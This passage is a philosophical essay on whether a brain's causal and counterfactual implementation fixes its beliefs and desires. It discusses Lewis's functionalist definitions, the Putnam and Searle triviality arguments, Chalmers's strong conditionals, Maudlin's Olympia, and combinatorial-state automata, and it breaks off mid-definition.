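# Do causal and counterfactual constraints on implementation fix what a brain believes and desires?

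## Beliefs, desires and planners as causal roles

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often describe the brain as a kind of computer, and a person's beliefs and desires as features of what it computes. This description relies on two ideas. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation it carries out, as when a pocket calculator does long division. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For example, a desire for coffee is whatever state makes people go to the kettle when they think there is coffee in the cupboard. Together, these ideas suggest that a detailed enough account of a brain's causal workings would settle what its owner believes and wants.

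Suppose neuroscientists had a complete wiring diagram of a woman's brain and knew which cells would fire, and what she would do, under every intervention, such as silencing or stimulating a neuron. Would they know what she wants? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin with a similar thought experiment and cite many earlier authors who held that good explanations of thought would still be far off. Those authors were mostly concerned with the level of description, because a record of billions of firing rates explains little until someone finds the algorithm in it. But even if someone found the algorithm, it might still be an open question which parts of it are the woman's beliefs, which are her desires, and which turn the two into action.

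### Functionalism

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, to behaviour and to other mental states. What the state is made of does not matter, so a Martian with no neurons could share a human's belief that it is going to rain. Functionalism grew partly out of the failure of logical behaviourism, which tried to translate every statement about the mind into a statement about dispositions to behave. Believing it will rain, for example, would amount to being disposed to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the stock counterexample of Gene, who may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Beliefs produce particular behaviour only in combination with desires, and desires only in combination with beliefs, so functionalists include relations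 to other mental states in their definition.

The first modern version of functionalism came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* recounts how Putnam noticed that the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, are defined by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and other machine states. He thought the same was true of mental states, and by 1967 he held that they are the states of a Turing machine with probabilities in its machine table. If that were right, finding the brain's machine table would come close to finding its beliefs. But a person has many beliefs and desires at once, while a machine-table state is a state of the whole system, which can be in only one such state at a time. Largely for this reason, most functionalists adopted a different way of defining mental states.

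Piccinini also distinguishes functionalism, a claim about what mental states are, from computationalism, the claim that the brain's functional organisation is computational. The early work blurred the two. Either could be true without the other, and a researcher could find the brain's program and still have no view about what makes something a belief.

### Lewis's definition

The method that replaced Putnam's comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who introduces it in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) with a story about a detective in a country house. The detective tells the assembled guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, so they know only what the detective has told them about the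 people named. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, because the detective used the names to mean whoever did those things.

Lewis treats common-sense psychology as a story of this kind. Write down everything that everybody knows about how perceptions cause mental states, how mental states cause one another and how they cause behaviour, and join it all into one long sentence T. Call the mental words in it t (the *T-terms*, for "theoretical") and the remaining words, which we understand already, the *O-terms*. Replace each mental word by a variable, and the result, T[x], contains only O-terms. Putting "there exist" in front gives the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory, after Frank Ramsey, who devised the technique:

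∃x T[x]

It says that some set of states or other stands in all those causal relations. Lewis adds that there is exactly one such set, and defines the mental words by it:

t = the unique x such that T[x]

For example, a theory of belief and desire could have just three clauses: seeing rain tends to cause the belief that it is raining, getting chilled tends to cause the desire to stay dry, and the belief and desire together tend to cause the person to take an umbrella. Replacing the mental words with variables gives the claim that there are states x and y such that seeing rain tends to cause x, getting chilled tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause umbrella-taking. If neural states N₁ and N₂, in that order, are the only pair that fits, then N₁ is the belief and N₂ is the desire. Each is defined partly through the other, but the definition is not circular because it introduces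 both at once.

The real theory would be far longer, but it would not need a separate term for each of the endless things a person might believe, because Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. He also allows some of the theory's clauses to be false. The states need only fit most of the clauses, or come closer to fitting them than any rival set does.

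The first premise of Lewis's argument, supplied by common-sense psychology, is that a mental state M is by definition the occupant of causal role R. The second is that neural state N is the occupant of R, a physiological discovery that the complete wiring diagram would supply. It follows that M is N, which answers the opening question, provided that R has only one occupant.

Suppose we change the example so that seeing rain and getting chilled each tend to cause both N₁ and N₂. The third clause requires only that the two states act together, so the three-clause theory is true whether N₁ is the belief and N₂ the desire or the reverse. Even if we know the complete wiring diagram and every causal fact about the two states, nothing in the theory favours one assignment over the other.

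In 1972, Lewis was inclined to say that if the detective's story turned out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and equally true of Green, White and Scarlet, then it was false and "X" named nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. On this view, a person has no beliefs or desires if two sets of brain states fill the roles equally well. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis thought it might be better, sometimes or always, to say that the name is ambiguous and refers to each candidate. The later view is easier to accept because it lets the person in such a case have beliefs and desires, but it concedes that there may be no single fact about which state is the belief.

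Most functionalists require the definition to have a unique solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the states that fit may differ between species or between people, but the definition is supposed to have exactly one solution within each individual. Requiring uniqueness does not guarantee it. A longer theory will rule out many competing solutions. For example, adding that the sight of sunshine tends to end the belief but not the desire might be enough to separate N₁ from N₂. But the tolerance for error that makes Lewis's definition believable also allows more candidates to satisfy it.

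### The basic terms

Several more terms need defining, and one example can illustrate them all. A small device sits by a front door and hands its owner an umbrella in wet weather.

A *finite-state automaton* (FSA) is an abstract machine with finitely many unstructured states and a table giving the next state and output for each combination of state and input. The device's automaton has two states, W and D, and three inputs: rain, sun and door. Rain sends it to W and sun sends it to D, whatever its current state, and neither produces an output. When the door opens, the automaton stays in its current state and outputs an umbrella in W and nothing in D.

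A *mapping* is a rule that assigns physical states of a system to states of an abstract computation. If the device stores the weather as a voltage, one mapping assigns voltages above three volts to W and all others to D.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) defines *implementation* in terms of such a mapping, f. Each line of the automaton's table has the form (I, S) → (S′, O), meaning that input I in state S leads to state S′ and output O. A physical system implements the automaton if, for every line of the table, being in a physical state s with f(s) = S while receiving an input i with f(i) = I causes the system to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and to produce an output o with f(o) = O. The umbrella device implements its automaton if rain causes the voltage to rise above three volts, an opening door at that voltage causes the umbrella to come out, and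 the other lines of the table also hold causally. Chalmers was answering Putnam's later argument that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton.

The remaining terms come from work on how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. A *policy* specifies what a system does in every situation. The device's policy is to hand over an umbrella when the door opens if the last weather it sensed was rain, and otherwise to do nothing. A *planner* is whatever turns beliefs and desires into action, including its errors and biases. For example, a person who wants to finish her tax return and knows when it is due, but still leaves it to the last night, has a procrastinating planner. A *decomposition* is an assignment of beliefs, desires and a planner that together produce the system's behaviour. In one decomposition, the device believes that it is raining, wants its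 owner to stay dry and carry nothing unnecessary, and chooses the best means to that end.

On another interpretation, the device has the same belief, wants its owner either soaked or carrying a needless umbrella, and has a planner that always picks the worst available means to its ends. The policy is exactly the same. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent desires by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, and a planner by a function p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. Mistakes of every kind count as part of p. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy π when p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns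 π no matter what reward function it receives.

So even perfect knowledge of how a system would behave in every possible situation doesn't rule out any desire. But the theorem puts no limits on the planner and leaves out what goes on inside the system, which a functionalist will want to examine.

### Two questions

When we look inside a system, we can ask which abstract computation it implements, and which parts of that computation are beliefs, which are desires, and which do the planning. A *reading* is an answer to the second question, given an answer to the first. It assigns a decomposition into beliefs, desires and planner to the parts of a system whose causal structure is already known.

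Chalmers ended his 1996 paper by calling the theory of implementation only half the story, "and the easy half". The umbrella device shows why knowing what a system implements need not tell us what it believes and desires. We know its automaton fully, including what it would do in circumstances that never arise, but we can still read state W in two ways. It could be the belief that it is raining, which leads to action because a standing desire to keep the owner dry is built into the circuit. Or it could be a desire to hand over an umbrella, which rain provokes and which leads to action because the circuit has, in effect, a standing belief that pushing out its arm will hand the umbrella over. The two readings agree on every voltage and every transition. Carrying information about the weather is not enough to make W a belief, since hunger carries information about the stomach and nobody takes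 it to be a belief that the stomach is empty.

Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Both figures are temperatures, but they have different causal roles. The first changes with the temperature of the room, while the second stays fixed and the furnace heats the room to reach it. A thermostat is very simple, so the example should be treated with care. Functionalists expect the far greater structure of a brain to leave correspondingly less room for rival interpretations, but whether it leaves none is disputed.

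A state's causal role seems to be a better guide to what the state is about than to which attitude it is, such as a belief or a desire. Geiger and colleagues consider a child who sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the relation within the second. Suppose her algorithm has an intermediate variable that compares the two faces in the second pair. If we grant that her inputs already represent those faces and her output represents yes or no, the variable's place in the algorithm gives good grounds for saying that it represents the faces as having the same expression. It carries that information, the rest of the algorithm uses it, and it can be wrong. But this concerns only the variable's content, and different attitudes can have the same content. As Chalmers points out, a system that believes a war has broken out is in a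 very different condition from one that has the war as its goal.

Getting from a brain's algorithm to its beliefs and desires requires a further theory, which philosophers call psychosemantics. Such a theory explains when a state has a given content and when it counts as a belief, a desire or something else. Chalmers thinks nobody has anything close to a complete one. The leading candidates appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract thought, and theories based on use often give no determinate answer. The classic use principle says that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true, so applying the principle requires already knowing the system's beliefs.

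Beliefs also may not correspond one by one to parts of the algorithm. Lewis compares a page of sentences with a map, both of which represent that one suburb of Melbourne lies east of another. A reader may be able to cut out a snippet of the page that represents only this fact, but any snippet of the map that shows both suburbs also shows something of their sizes, their shapes and the border between them. Lewis thought common-sense psychology leaves open whether the mind is more like the page or the map, and he assigned content primarily to the entire system of beliefs and desires. On that view, scientists with the complete wiring diagram might be right about everything the woman believes and wants, and still find no group of neurons that is her belief that it is raining.

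## Putnam's and Searle's arguments and the demand for counterfactual support

The umbrella device implements its automaton because rain and sunshine cause its voltage to change as the automaton's table requires. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. This is called a *triviality argument* because, if it is sound, implementation is so easy that learning that a system computes something tells us almost nothing about it. If Putnam was right, and if having beliefs and desires consists in implementing the right automaton, then a rock has all the beliefs and desires that any person has.

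### Putnam's rock

Putnam began with automata that take no input, so their tables list only which state follows each state. His example alternates between two states, A and B, so seven steps starting from A give the sequence ABABABA. He set out to show that a rock goes through this sequence between 12:00 and 12:07.

The proof depends on the physical premise that an ordinary open system is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. Putnam called this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. Nothing completely shields a rock from the gravitational and electromagnetic signals of natural clocks such as the solar system, and Putnam thought these signals would leave a different imprint on it at every moment. In Chalmers's reconstruction, the argument then has three steps.

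1. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Since the rock never repeats a total state, no state belongs to two of these sets.
2. Define physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
3. Map a to A and b to B. The rock is in a during the first minute, in b during the second, and so on until it is in a again during the seventh. Under this mapping it runs ABABABA.

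The same recipe works for any other automaton without input. We list the states the automaton would go through in order, divide the rock's history into that many intervals, and group the intervals that need the same label. The times only pick out sets of physical states. A rock that somehow entered one of the total states in s₁ at midnight would still be in a, so Putnam has not built the time of day into his states. Some critics object that a is a jumble of unrelated physical conditions. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

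Putnam also wanted to show that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. Suppose a being who knows the laws of physics and can do any calculation is told that the rock is in a at a certain moment, and what the conditions on its surface are then. Physical fields vary continuously, so the surface as it is at 12:02 cannot enclose the interior as it is at 12:04. The being can therefore work out the rock's total state at the moment in question. Given the surface conditions from then on, it can also calculate that the rock will pass into b.

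Chrisley, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, doubts the physics behind Putnam's premise that systems never repeat themselves. Signals from two clocks can cancel out, and some systems may flip back and forth between two conditions each time a signal arrives. Such a system would have too few distinct states to implement a larger automaton. These doubts are fair but make little difference, because a proof that covered only systems that never repeat themselves would do nearly as much damage. Chalmers grants Putnam the premise for this reason.

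### Searle's wall

John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association published in 1990. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

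Searle gave no proof that his wall implements WordStar, but Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, supplied one. He starts with a real computer running WordStar and a record of what its registers, the small stores that hold the data it is working on, contain at every step. He then lets parts of the wall stand for the registers and labels their condition during each successive interval with the recorded contents. Schweizer (2019) reports in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* that Copeland regarded this as essentially a variant of an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has any given structure under some relation, so a purely structural claim establishes little more than how many things there are.

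Putnam's argument fails if each physical system realises only a few automata. Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that required causal relations among program states, would probably stop walls from running WordStar. He didn't think this would help, because his deeper complaint was that computation is *observer-relative*. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, but anything can be a 0 or a 1 if someone treats it as one. He compared computers to chairs. Explorers might find objects with a convenient shape for sitting on, but nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one. Scientists might likewise find events in Searle's brain with the same structure as a text editor's program, but he denied that the brain would be computing anything unless someone interpreted the events that way. If he was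 right, this would hold even if his brain were the only object with that structure.

Chrisley answers by separating being interpreted from being interpretable. Whether anyone has interpreted an object as a particular machine depends only on the interpreters, but whether anyone could do so under fixed rules also depends on the object. Chalmers similarly allows observers to choose which of a system's computations to talk about, but not which ones it implements. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, keeps more of Searle's view. He agrees that computers literally compute, but thinks they do so only because someone has assigned labels to their internal states.

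This dispute matters less for beliefs and desires than it might seem to. Under Lewis's definitions, a state is a belief if it has the right causes and effects, whether or not anyone treats it as a symbol. Searle grants that the brain could have the right pattern, and a functionalist needs little more from him if that pattern consists of causal relations and not just a sequence of events. Putnam's argument is more dangerous to functionalists because it threatens to show that having such a pattern is trivial.

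### From functionalism to behaviourism

Putnam accepted that his theorem does not extend to every automaton with inputs and outputs, since a rock cannot read a keyboard or print a page. He claimed only that any system with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton that would produce those outputs from those inputs. Suppose an object receives the string "111111" at 12:00 and prints "11" at 12:07, and some automaton would have done the same by passing through a certain series of states. We can divide the object's history into intervals, as we did with the rock, and label each interval with the state the automaton would have been in.

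One could try to save the unrestricted theorem by counting whatever happens on the surface of the rock as its input and output. Chrisley objects that we have to decide in advance what counts as an output. If the output is a character on a screen, the states of his office wall don't affect it. If anything the wall does can count as the output, we can guarantee the wall will produce it, but we have no idea what it will look like.

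Even the narrower claim has striking consequences, because very different automata can have the same inputs and outputs. One of Chalmers's examples is an automaton that outputs zero whatever it receives. Another receives a number and checks exhaustively whether it is prime, but outputs zero throughout, whatever the answer. Chrisley imagines a program that calculates spacecraft trajectories and has run only three times. By Putnam's reasoning, the program is computationally no different from a table of the three answers.

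Putnam concluded that having a certain functional organisation amounts to behaving as if one had it, and so that functionalism implies behaviourism. This would be a serious problem for functionalists, who introduced inner states to account for people like Gene, who enjoys singing in the rain. They would also have no reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because if a system's inner organisation amounts to no more than its policy, examining that organisation can't narrow down what the system desires.

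### What the rock would have done

A system implements an automaton only if certain conditional statements are true of it, such as "if it is in a, it goes into b". A material conditional is a weak kind of conditional that is true unless the "if" part holds and the "then" part fails. The rock satisfies these easily. Chalmers requires *strong conditionals*, which say that if the system were in a, it would go into b, however it came to be in a. He finds that the rock fails this test in two ways.

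One failure concerns the transitions that did happen. The rock went from a to b at 12:01, but it is an open system, so a passing lorry or a change in the sunlight could have sent it into some other state. Putnam's calculating being could predict b only because we told it what would happen on the rock's surface during the following minute. Chalmers thinks this information is illegitimate, because the state during one interval is supposed to determine the state during the next, and anybody could predict the later state if given enough information about the later interval.

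The other failure concerns transitions that did not happen. Suppose the automaton's table also contains states C and D, with C leading to D, but the run from A never reaches them. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to C and D. We could assign some that the rock was never in, but then the material conditional "if the rock is in C, it goes into D" would be true merely because the rock is never in C. We would have no reason to think that the rock *would* go into D if it were in C. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on a single run. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to cover every state of the automaton and the strong conditionals to hold for every line of its table.

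Putnam anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals. He considered a requirement from Lewis's theory of causation, that if the rock had not been in state a, it would not have gone into state b. To evaluate this, we have to decide which unrealised situations are most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought that notion of similarity was vaguer than the notion of computation it was supposed to clarify. Chalmers replies that strong conditionals don't involve similarity. They cover all the situations in which the system is in state a, or perhaps all but the extraordinary ones, just as the law of gravity covers all bodies with mass. A regularity that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual surroundings, would not be a law.

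Chrisley argues that Putnam's mistake lies in his idea of a cause. Putnam took this idea from mathematical physics, and he admitted that it allows a man's facial twitch to predict a glass breaking as well as the stone he drops on it does. Suppose that, given the conditions, only two things could happen: the man twitches and drops the stone, or he does neither. The twitch and the stone then predict the breakage equally well, and the physicist's formalism does not distinguish between them. Anyone who counts causes this way will find them everywhere, and so will find computation everywhere too. Chrisley prefers the common-sense notion of a cause, although he admits that a full account of it may take a long time to develop. Chalmers's strong conditionals are more definite and do not depend on such an account.

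Chrisley also explains that we should want causation because we use computational descriptions to predict what a system will do. Putnam's mapping was made for seven minutes of a rock's history. To extend it to 12:08, someone would have to watch the rock for another minute and then add the state it had reached to the right group.

Copeland's reply includes a similar point about timing. According to Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Copeland finds three defects in the labelling of the wall. The real computer did all the computing, and the labels came afterwards. The labels apply only to the recorded interval, and they don't support claims about what the machine would have done with other data. Copeland calls a labelling "honest" only if nobody devised it after the fact and it makes the appropriate counterfactuals true. He treats these as separate conditions and thinks either is enough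 to exclude the wall.

Scheutz tries to meet both conditions with a wall that implements any finite automaton. His mapping ties the automaton's *n*th input to the conditions on the wall's surface at the *n*th interval, whatever they are. But he defines the mapping only for the input string that actually arrives, and he concedes that the counterfactual condition is then satisfied "vacuously". A strong conditional can't be satisfied that way. Scheutz makes a better point when he notes that a strong magnetic field will stop a real computer from working properly. If the conditionals had to hold in all circumstances, nothing would implement anything, so they must be restricted in some way to normal conditions. Chalmers leaves the exact form of that restriction open.

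Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, discuss the milder worry that a counterfactual account of computation implies that every deterministic physical system computes some function. Chalmers accepts a similar claim, because every system implements a one-state automaton. Both claims are much weaker than Putnam's theorem, since the planets could compute their own orbits without also running WordStar.

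### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a rock can pass his test if it has two extra parts, a *clock* and a *dial*. A clock reliably goes through a long series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial can be in any of many positions and stays in whichever one it starts in. Both are easy to find, since radioactive decay might provide a clock and marks on a rock can act as a dial.

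Any such system implements every automaton without inputs. For example, it implements a four-state automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A.

1. Write [i, j] for the physical state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. The clock always advances and the dial never moves, so [1, j] reliably leads to [2, j], then to [3, j], and so on.
2. Suppose the dial is actually at 1. Label [1, 1] as A, [2, 1] as B, [3, 1] as A, and continue in the same way.
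3. C and D have not come up, so use a dial position that the system is not in. Label [1, 2] as C and [2, 2] as D. The automaton goes from D to A, so label [3, 2] as A, [4, 2] as B, and so on.
4. Group together all the physical states that have the same label.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B | A |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | A | B | A |

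Each tick of the clock moves the system one column to the right, and every move matches a line of the automaton's table. The bottom row, where the dial is at 2, matters because the actual run never reaches it. If the system were in C, it would go into D, because it is in C only when the clock is at 1 and the dial is at 2, and the clock would then advance. For a larger automaton, we add dial positions until every state has a label. To avoid running out of labels at the last tick, Chalmers assumes that the clock has infinitely many states, which he thinks is realistic for most continuous systems.

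This mapping also seems to pass Copeland's test, because anyone could write it down before the clock started and it supports the counterfactuals. It even lets us predict what the system will do. Chalmers thinks the problem lies in the automata. An automaton without inputs can only follow a fixed path that eventually repeats, so it is not very surprising that a clock can do the same. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through a fixed series of states, but a thinking person would have gone through different ones if the world had been different.

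One might object that some people can neither sense nor move and still have minds. Chalmers replies that we can draw the boundary of the system further in. Stimulating such a person's visual cortex would change her later states in complicated ways, so she still implements an automaton with inputs, even if none are arriving.

### A device that prints only zeros

The clock and dial cannot implement an automaton whose next state depends on its input. Suppose the automaton in state A should go to B if it receives a 0 and to C if it receives a 1. The clock advances the same way in either case, so its next physical state would have to count as both B and C.

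To get around this, Chalmers replaces the clock with an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. This could be a device that scratches a new mark for each input. He then proves that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system.

Suppose a device records its inputs and always outputs zero, and we want it to implement the primality tester. When this automaton is ready and receives a number, it divides the number by 2, then by 3, and so on, moving to the next divisor each time it receives a "tick". The number must be below some limit because the automaton is finite. The automaton also outputs only zeros.

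1. With the dial at 1 and nothing on the record, label the device's state "ready".
2. For every possible sequence of inputs, work out which state the tester would reach from "ready", and give that label to the physical state in which the device has recorded that sequence. The record "7" gets the label "dividing 7 by 2", and the record "7, tick" gets "dividing 7 by 3". After a 7 and five ticks, the label is "7 is prime".
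3. If some states of the tester never come up, choose one of them, assign it to the device with the dial at 2 and an empty record, and repeat the procedure. Continue with further dial positions until every state has a label.
4. Group together all the physical states that have the same label.

The device satisfies the strong conditionals. When it is in any state labelled "dividing 7 by 3" and receives a tick, it adds the tick to its record. By construction, the new record is labelled "dividing 7 by 4", the state the tester would have entered. Since no two sequences leave the same record, no physical state needs two labels. The outputs match because they are all zeros. The device therefore satisfies every line of the tester's table, including the lines for numbers it never receives, although it has never divided anything. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but thinks his definition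 commits him to it.

Whoever wrote the mapping did the divisions. Copeland said much the same about the wall, but his two conditions don't seem to help here, because the mapping covers every input in advance and makes the counterfactuals true. Chrisley comes closer by proposing a limit on how complex an interpretation may be in relation to the thing it interprets. He argues from an imagined case in which someone claims that a steel ball runs Mycin, an expert system, and defends the claim with an interpretation a thousand times as long as the program. Chrisley thinks the interpreter would be running Mycin, not the ball. His limit would probably exclude the zero-printing device, since the device is very simple but the mapping has to contain the tester's whole table. However, Chrisley says the idea needs much more work, and he offers no measure of complexity.

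The result applies to people as well. Chalmers points out that if two people would behave the same way in all circumstances, and each carries a dial and a video camera that records their inputs, then each implements the other's automaton. If automata of this kind fix what people believe and want, the two must believe and want the same things, however differently their brains work. Most people don't carry this equipment, but that hardly helps functionalists.

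Chalmers gives another argument for the same conclusion that doesn't involve cameras or dials. Suppose a system implements two automata, each sufficient to produce its behaviour, and the more complex one implements the simpler one. A tempting principle is that the system's mind then depends only on the simpler automaton. But a standard theorem about finite automata implies that any two with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton with that behaviour. Given the principle, two people with the same input-output behaviour would therefore have identical minds. To avoid this conclusion, we must either reject the principle or deny that finite automata with unstructured states are the right basis for describing minds.

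A requirement of causal relevance would seem to exclude the marks on the record, which make no difference to what the zero-printing device does, but also the divisions in a genuine primality tester that always outputs zero, since they don't affect its output. Chalmers leaves this option open but prefers to require states with separately variable parts, in what he calls combinatorial-state automata.

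Schweizer would accept all of these mappings. He imagines a bucket of water whose molecules, under some mapping, implement the computational architecture of the human mind. He argues that this leads to absurdity only if we also assume that implementing the right architecture is enough for having a mind. Chalmers (2012) defends this assumption, the thesis of computational sufficiency, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Schweizer rejects it and holds that a mind also needs a rich set of capacities for dealing with the world, which buckets lack.

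Schweizer's proposal explains why we need not attribute desires to a bucket, but it offers little help with the woman whose brain we have mapped completely, because she already has the capacities the bucket lacks. If any mapping counts as implementation once the behaviour is right, Putnam's narrower claim holds for her, and she implements every automaton that would behave as she does. Schweizer wants a computational theory to specify the internal steps between input and output, but on his liberal view of implementation, the facts about her brain could not determine which steps those are.

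### Machinery that never moves

The strong conditionals are too weak to exclude the zero-printing device. Other critics think these conditionals are the wrong kind of requirement, because a system's mind would then depend on things that never happen.

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) asks how little a machine could do and still run a program that is supposed to produce an experience, such as a toothache. He starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, which stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. On one run, Klara visits some of the troughs in a particular order, filling some and draining others. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in that order, adding duplicates connected by pipes wherever Klara would return to the same trough. He then replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row and fills or drains each trough according to a fixed schedule.

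The arm makes all the changes that Klara would have made, but it would do so whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't running any interesting program. Maudlin restores the missing counterfactuals by putting a float in each trough and chaining it to a jammed copy of Klara. If a trough had the wrong contents, its float would move and free that copy, which would take over from the arm. He calls the whole machine Olympia, and counts it as being in the state required at a given step if either the arm is over the right trough or a free copy of Klara is in that state. This groups states disjunctively, a little as Putnam does, but the strong conditionals hold.

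On the original run, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays jammed. Now suppose someone slips a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, so that the copies would jam again if their chains freed them. Olympia no longer satisfies the conditionals. If running the program is what produces the toothache, the toothache must disappear, even though the arm moves exactly as before and nothing touches the metal. Maudlin thinks this is incredible, because an experience at a given time should depend on the physical activity at that time. He compares Olympia to a pinball machine with a few pins removed that the ball never reaches. Removing them changes what the ball would have done on other shots but not its actual path.

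Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion by adapting an argument of Chalmers's own. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that a person's experiences would not fade if chips that worked in the same way replaced her neurons one at a time. Bishop imagines a robot, R1, which looks at a red square and, by hypothesis, has a vivid experience of red. He then deletes, one by one, the branches of its program that the robot does not take. After enough deletions, R1 becomes R2, which can only go through one fixed series of states. The square stays in view throughout, and the robot keeps reporting that it is red. If R2 has no experience, the experience must have faded or vanished along the way, even though each step removed only instructions that the robot was not going to use.

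According to Bishop, Chalmers answers that the two cases differ. The person with chips in her head still responds to the world as she did before, but R2 has lost its sensitivity to input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replies that losing this sensitivity cannot matter in itself. If damage to R1's camera system left an image of a red square permanently in the store its program reads from, R1 would report red whatever was in front of it. Its program would still run as usual, and Bishop sees no reason for its experience to change.

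This reply seems weaker than the original argument. The damaged R1 is insensitive to light, but its program still has all its branches, and it would report blue if the image in the store turned blue. It resembles the person who can neither sense nor move, whose inner responses Chalmers counts as sensitivity to input, whereas R2 has lost those responses. Bishop's gradual deletions remain a problem, however, because Chalmers still has to explain how unused instructions can affect what a robot feels. He has no full answer to Maudlin either. In 1996 he insisted that counterfactual conditionals are part of what makes something a computation, and added in a footnote that Maudlin's argument needed its own detailed treatment.

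### Toothaches, beliefs and desires

Maudlin chose consciousness as his target because an experience such as a toothache is wholly present while it lasts. Beliefs and desires seem different. A woman who believes that her train leaves at nine still believes it while absorbed in a crossword, and part of what we mean is that she would jump up if she noticed it was ten to nine. Philosophers commonly take beliefs and desires to be dispositions of this kind, as fragility is a disposition to break.

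Dispositions can change without any change in what is currently happening. A rope that has rotted on its hook is no longer strong, even if nobody has pulled on it. Maudlin imagines two recordings of a brain in which the same neurons fire, although between the recordings someone has cut a connection that none of the active neurons used. He finds it absurd that the person might be conscious during the first recording and not during the second. But if the woman's memory of the timetable would have influenced her plans through the cut connection, she would now miss her train, and it would not be absurd to say that she no longer believes it leaves at nine, or at least that her belief has lost much of what made it a belief.

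Maudlin concedes that the more dispositional a mental property is, the easier it is to accept that it depends on idle machinery. But he doesn't think this saves computational accounts of intelligence and understanding, because people exercise these capacities in particular acts. Suppose Olympia solves a problem intelligently because it runs an intelligent program. Moving the pieces of metal a few centimetres into the way would then make it solve the problem stupidly, although the arm does exactly the same thing. If its outputs are sentences, it would no longer mean anything by them. Maudlin also mentions a sense of "understanding" that requires consciousness. If belief requires consciousness too, the toothache argument applies to it directly.

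His point about acts is a good one, but whether someone has a belief is a different question. When the woman finally runs for a taxi, we say she did so because she wanted to catch the train and believed it was about to leave. We mean to cite what actually moved her, and a mechanism that stayed jammed the whole time did not move her. A functionalist could therefore say that Olympia has a belief in virtue of everything it would do, including what the copies of Klara would do, and still deny that Olympia acts on the belief when only the arm is moving. This answer keeps the strong conditionals as a condition for having beliefs and desires. But we could not work out from a complete list of them, for a brain or for Olympia, which belief and which desire produced any particular act.

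## Combinatorial-state automata

The zero-printing device counts as a primality tester because the states of an FSA have no parts. A real tester might store the number in one register and set a flag in another when it finds a divisor. An engineer could set the flag without changing the number. The zero-printing device has only a record of its inputs, and nothing in it corresponds to the flag. Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have separate components, and he counts a physical system as implementing one only if the system has a separate part for each component.

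### States with parts

The internal state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* (CSA) is a list, or vector, of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component can take finitely many values, which Chalmers calls substates. The components could be the squares on a Turing machine's tape or the variables in a program. Inputs and outputs can be vectors too, [I¹, …, Iᵏ] and [O¹, …, Oˡ]. Each component has its own rule, which gives its next value from the whole of the old state and input, and so does each part of the output:

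S′ⁱ = Fᵢ([S¹, …, Sⁿ], [I¹, …, Iᵏ])

Oʲ = Gⱼ([S¹, …, Sⁿ], [I¹, …, Iᵏ])

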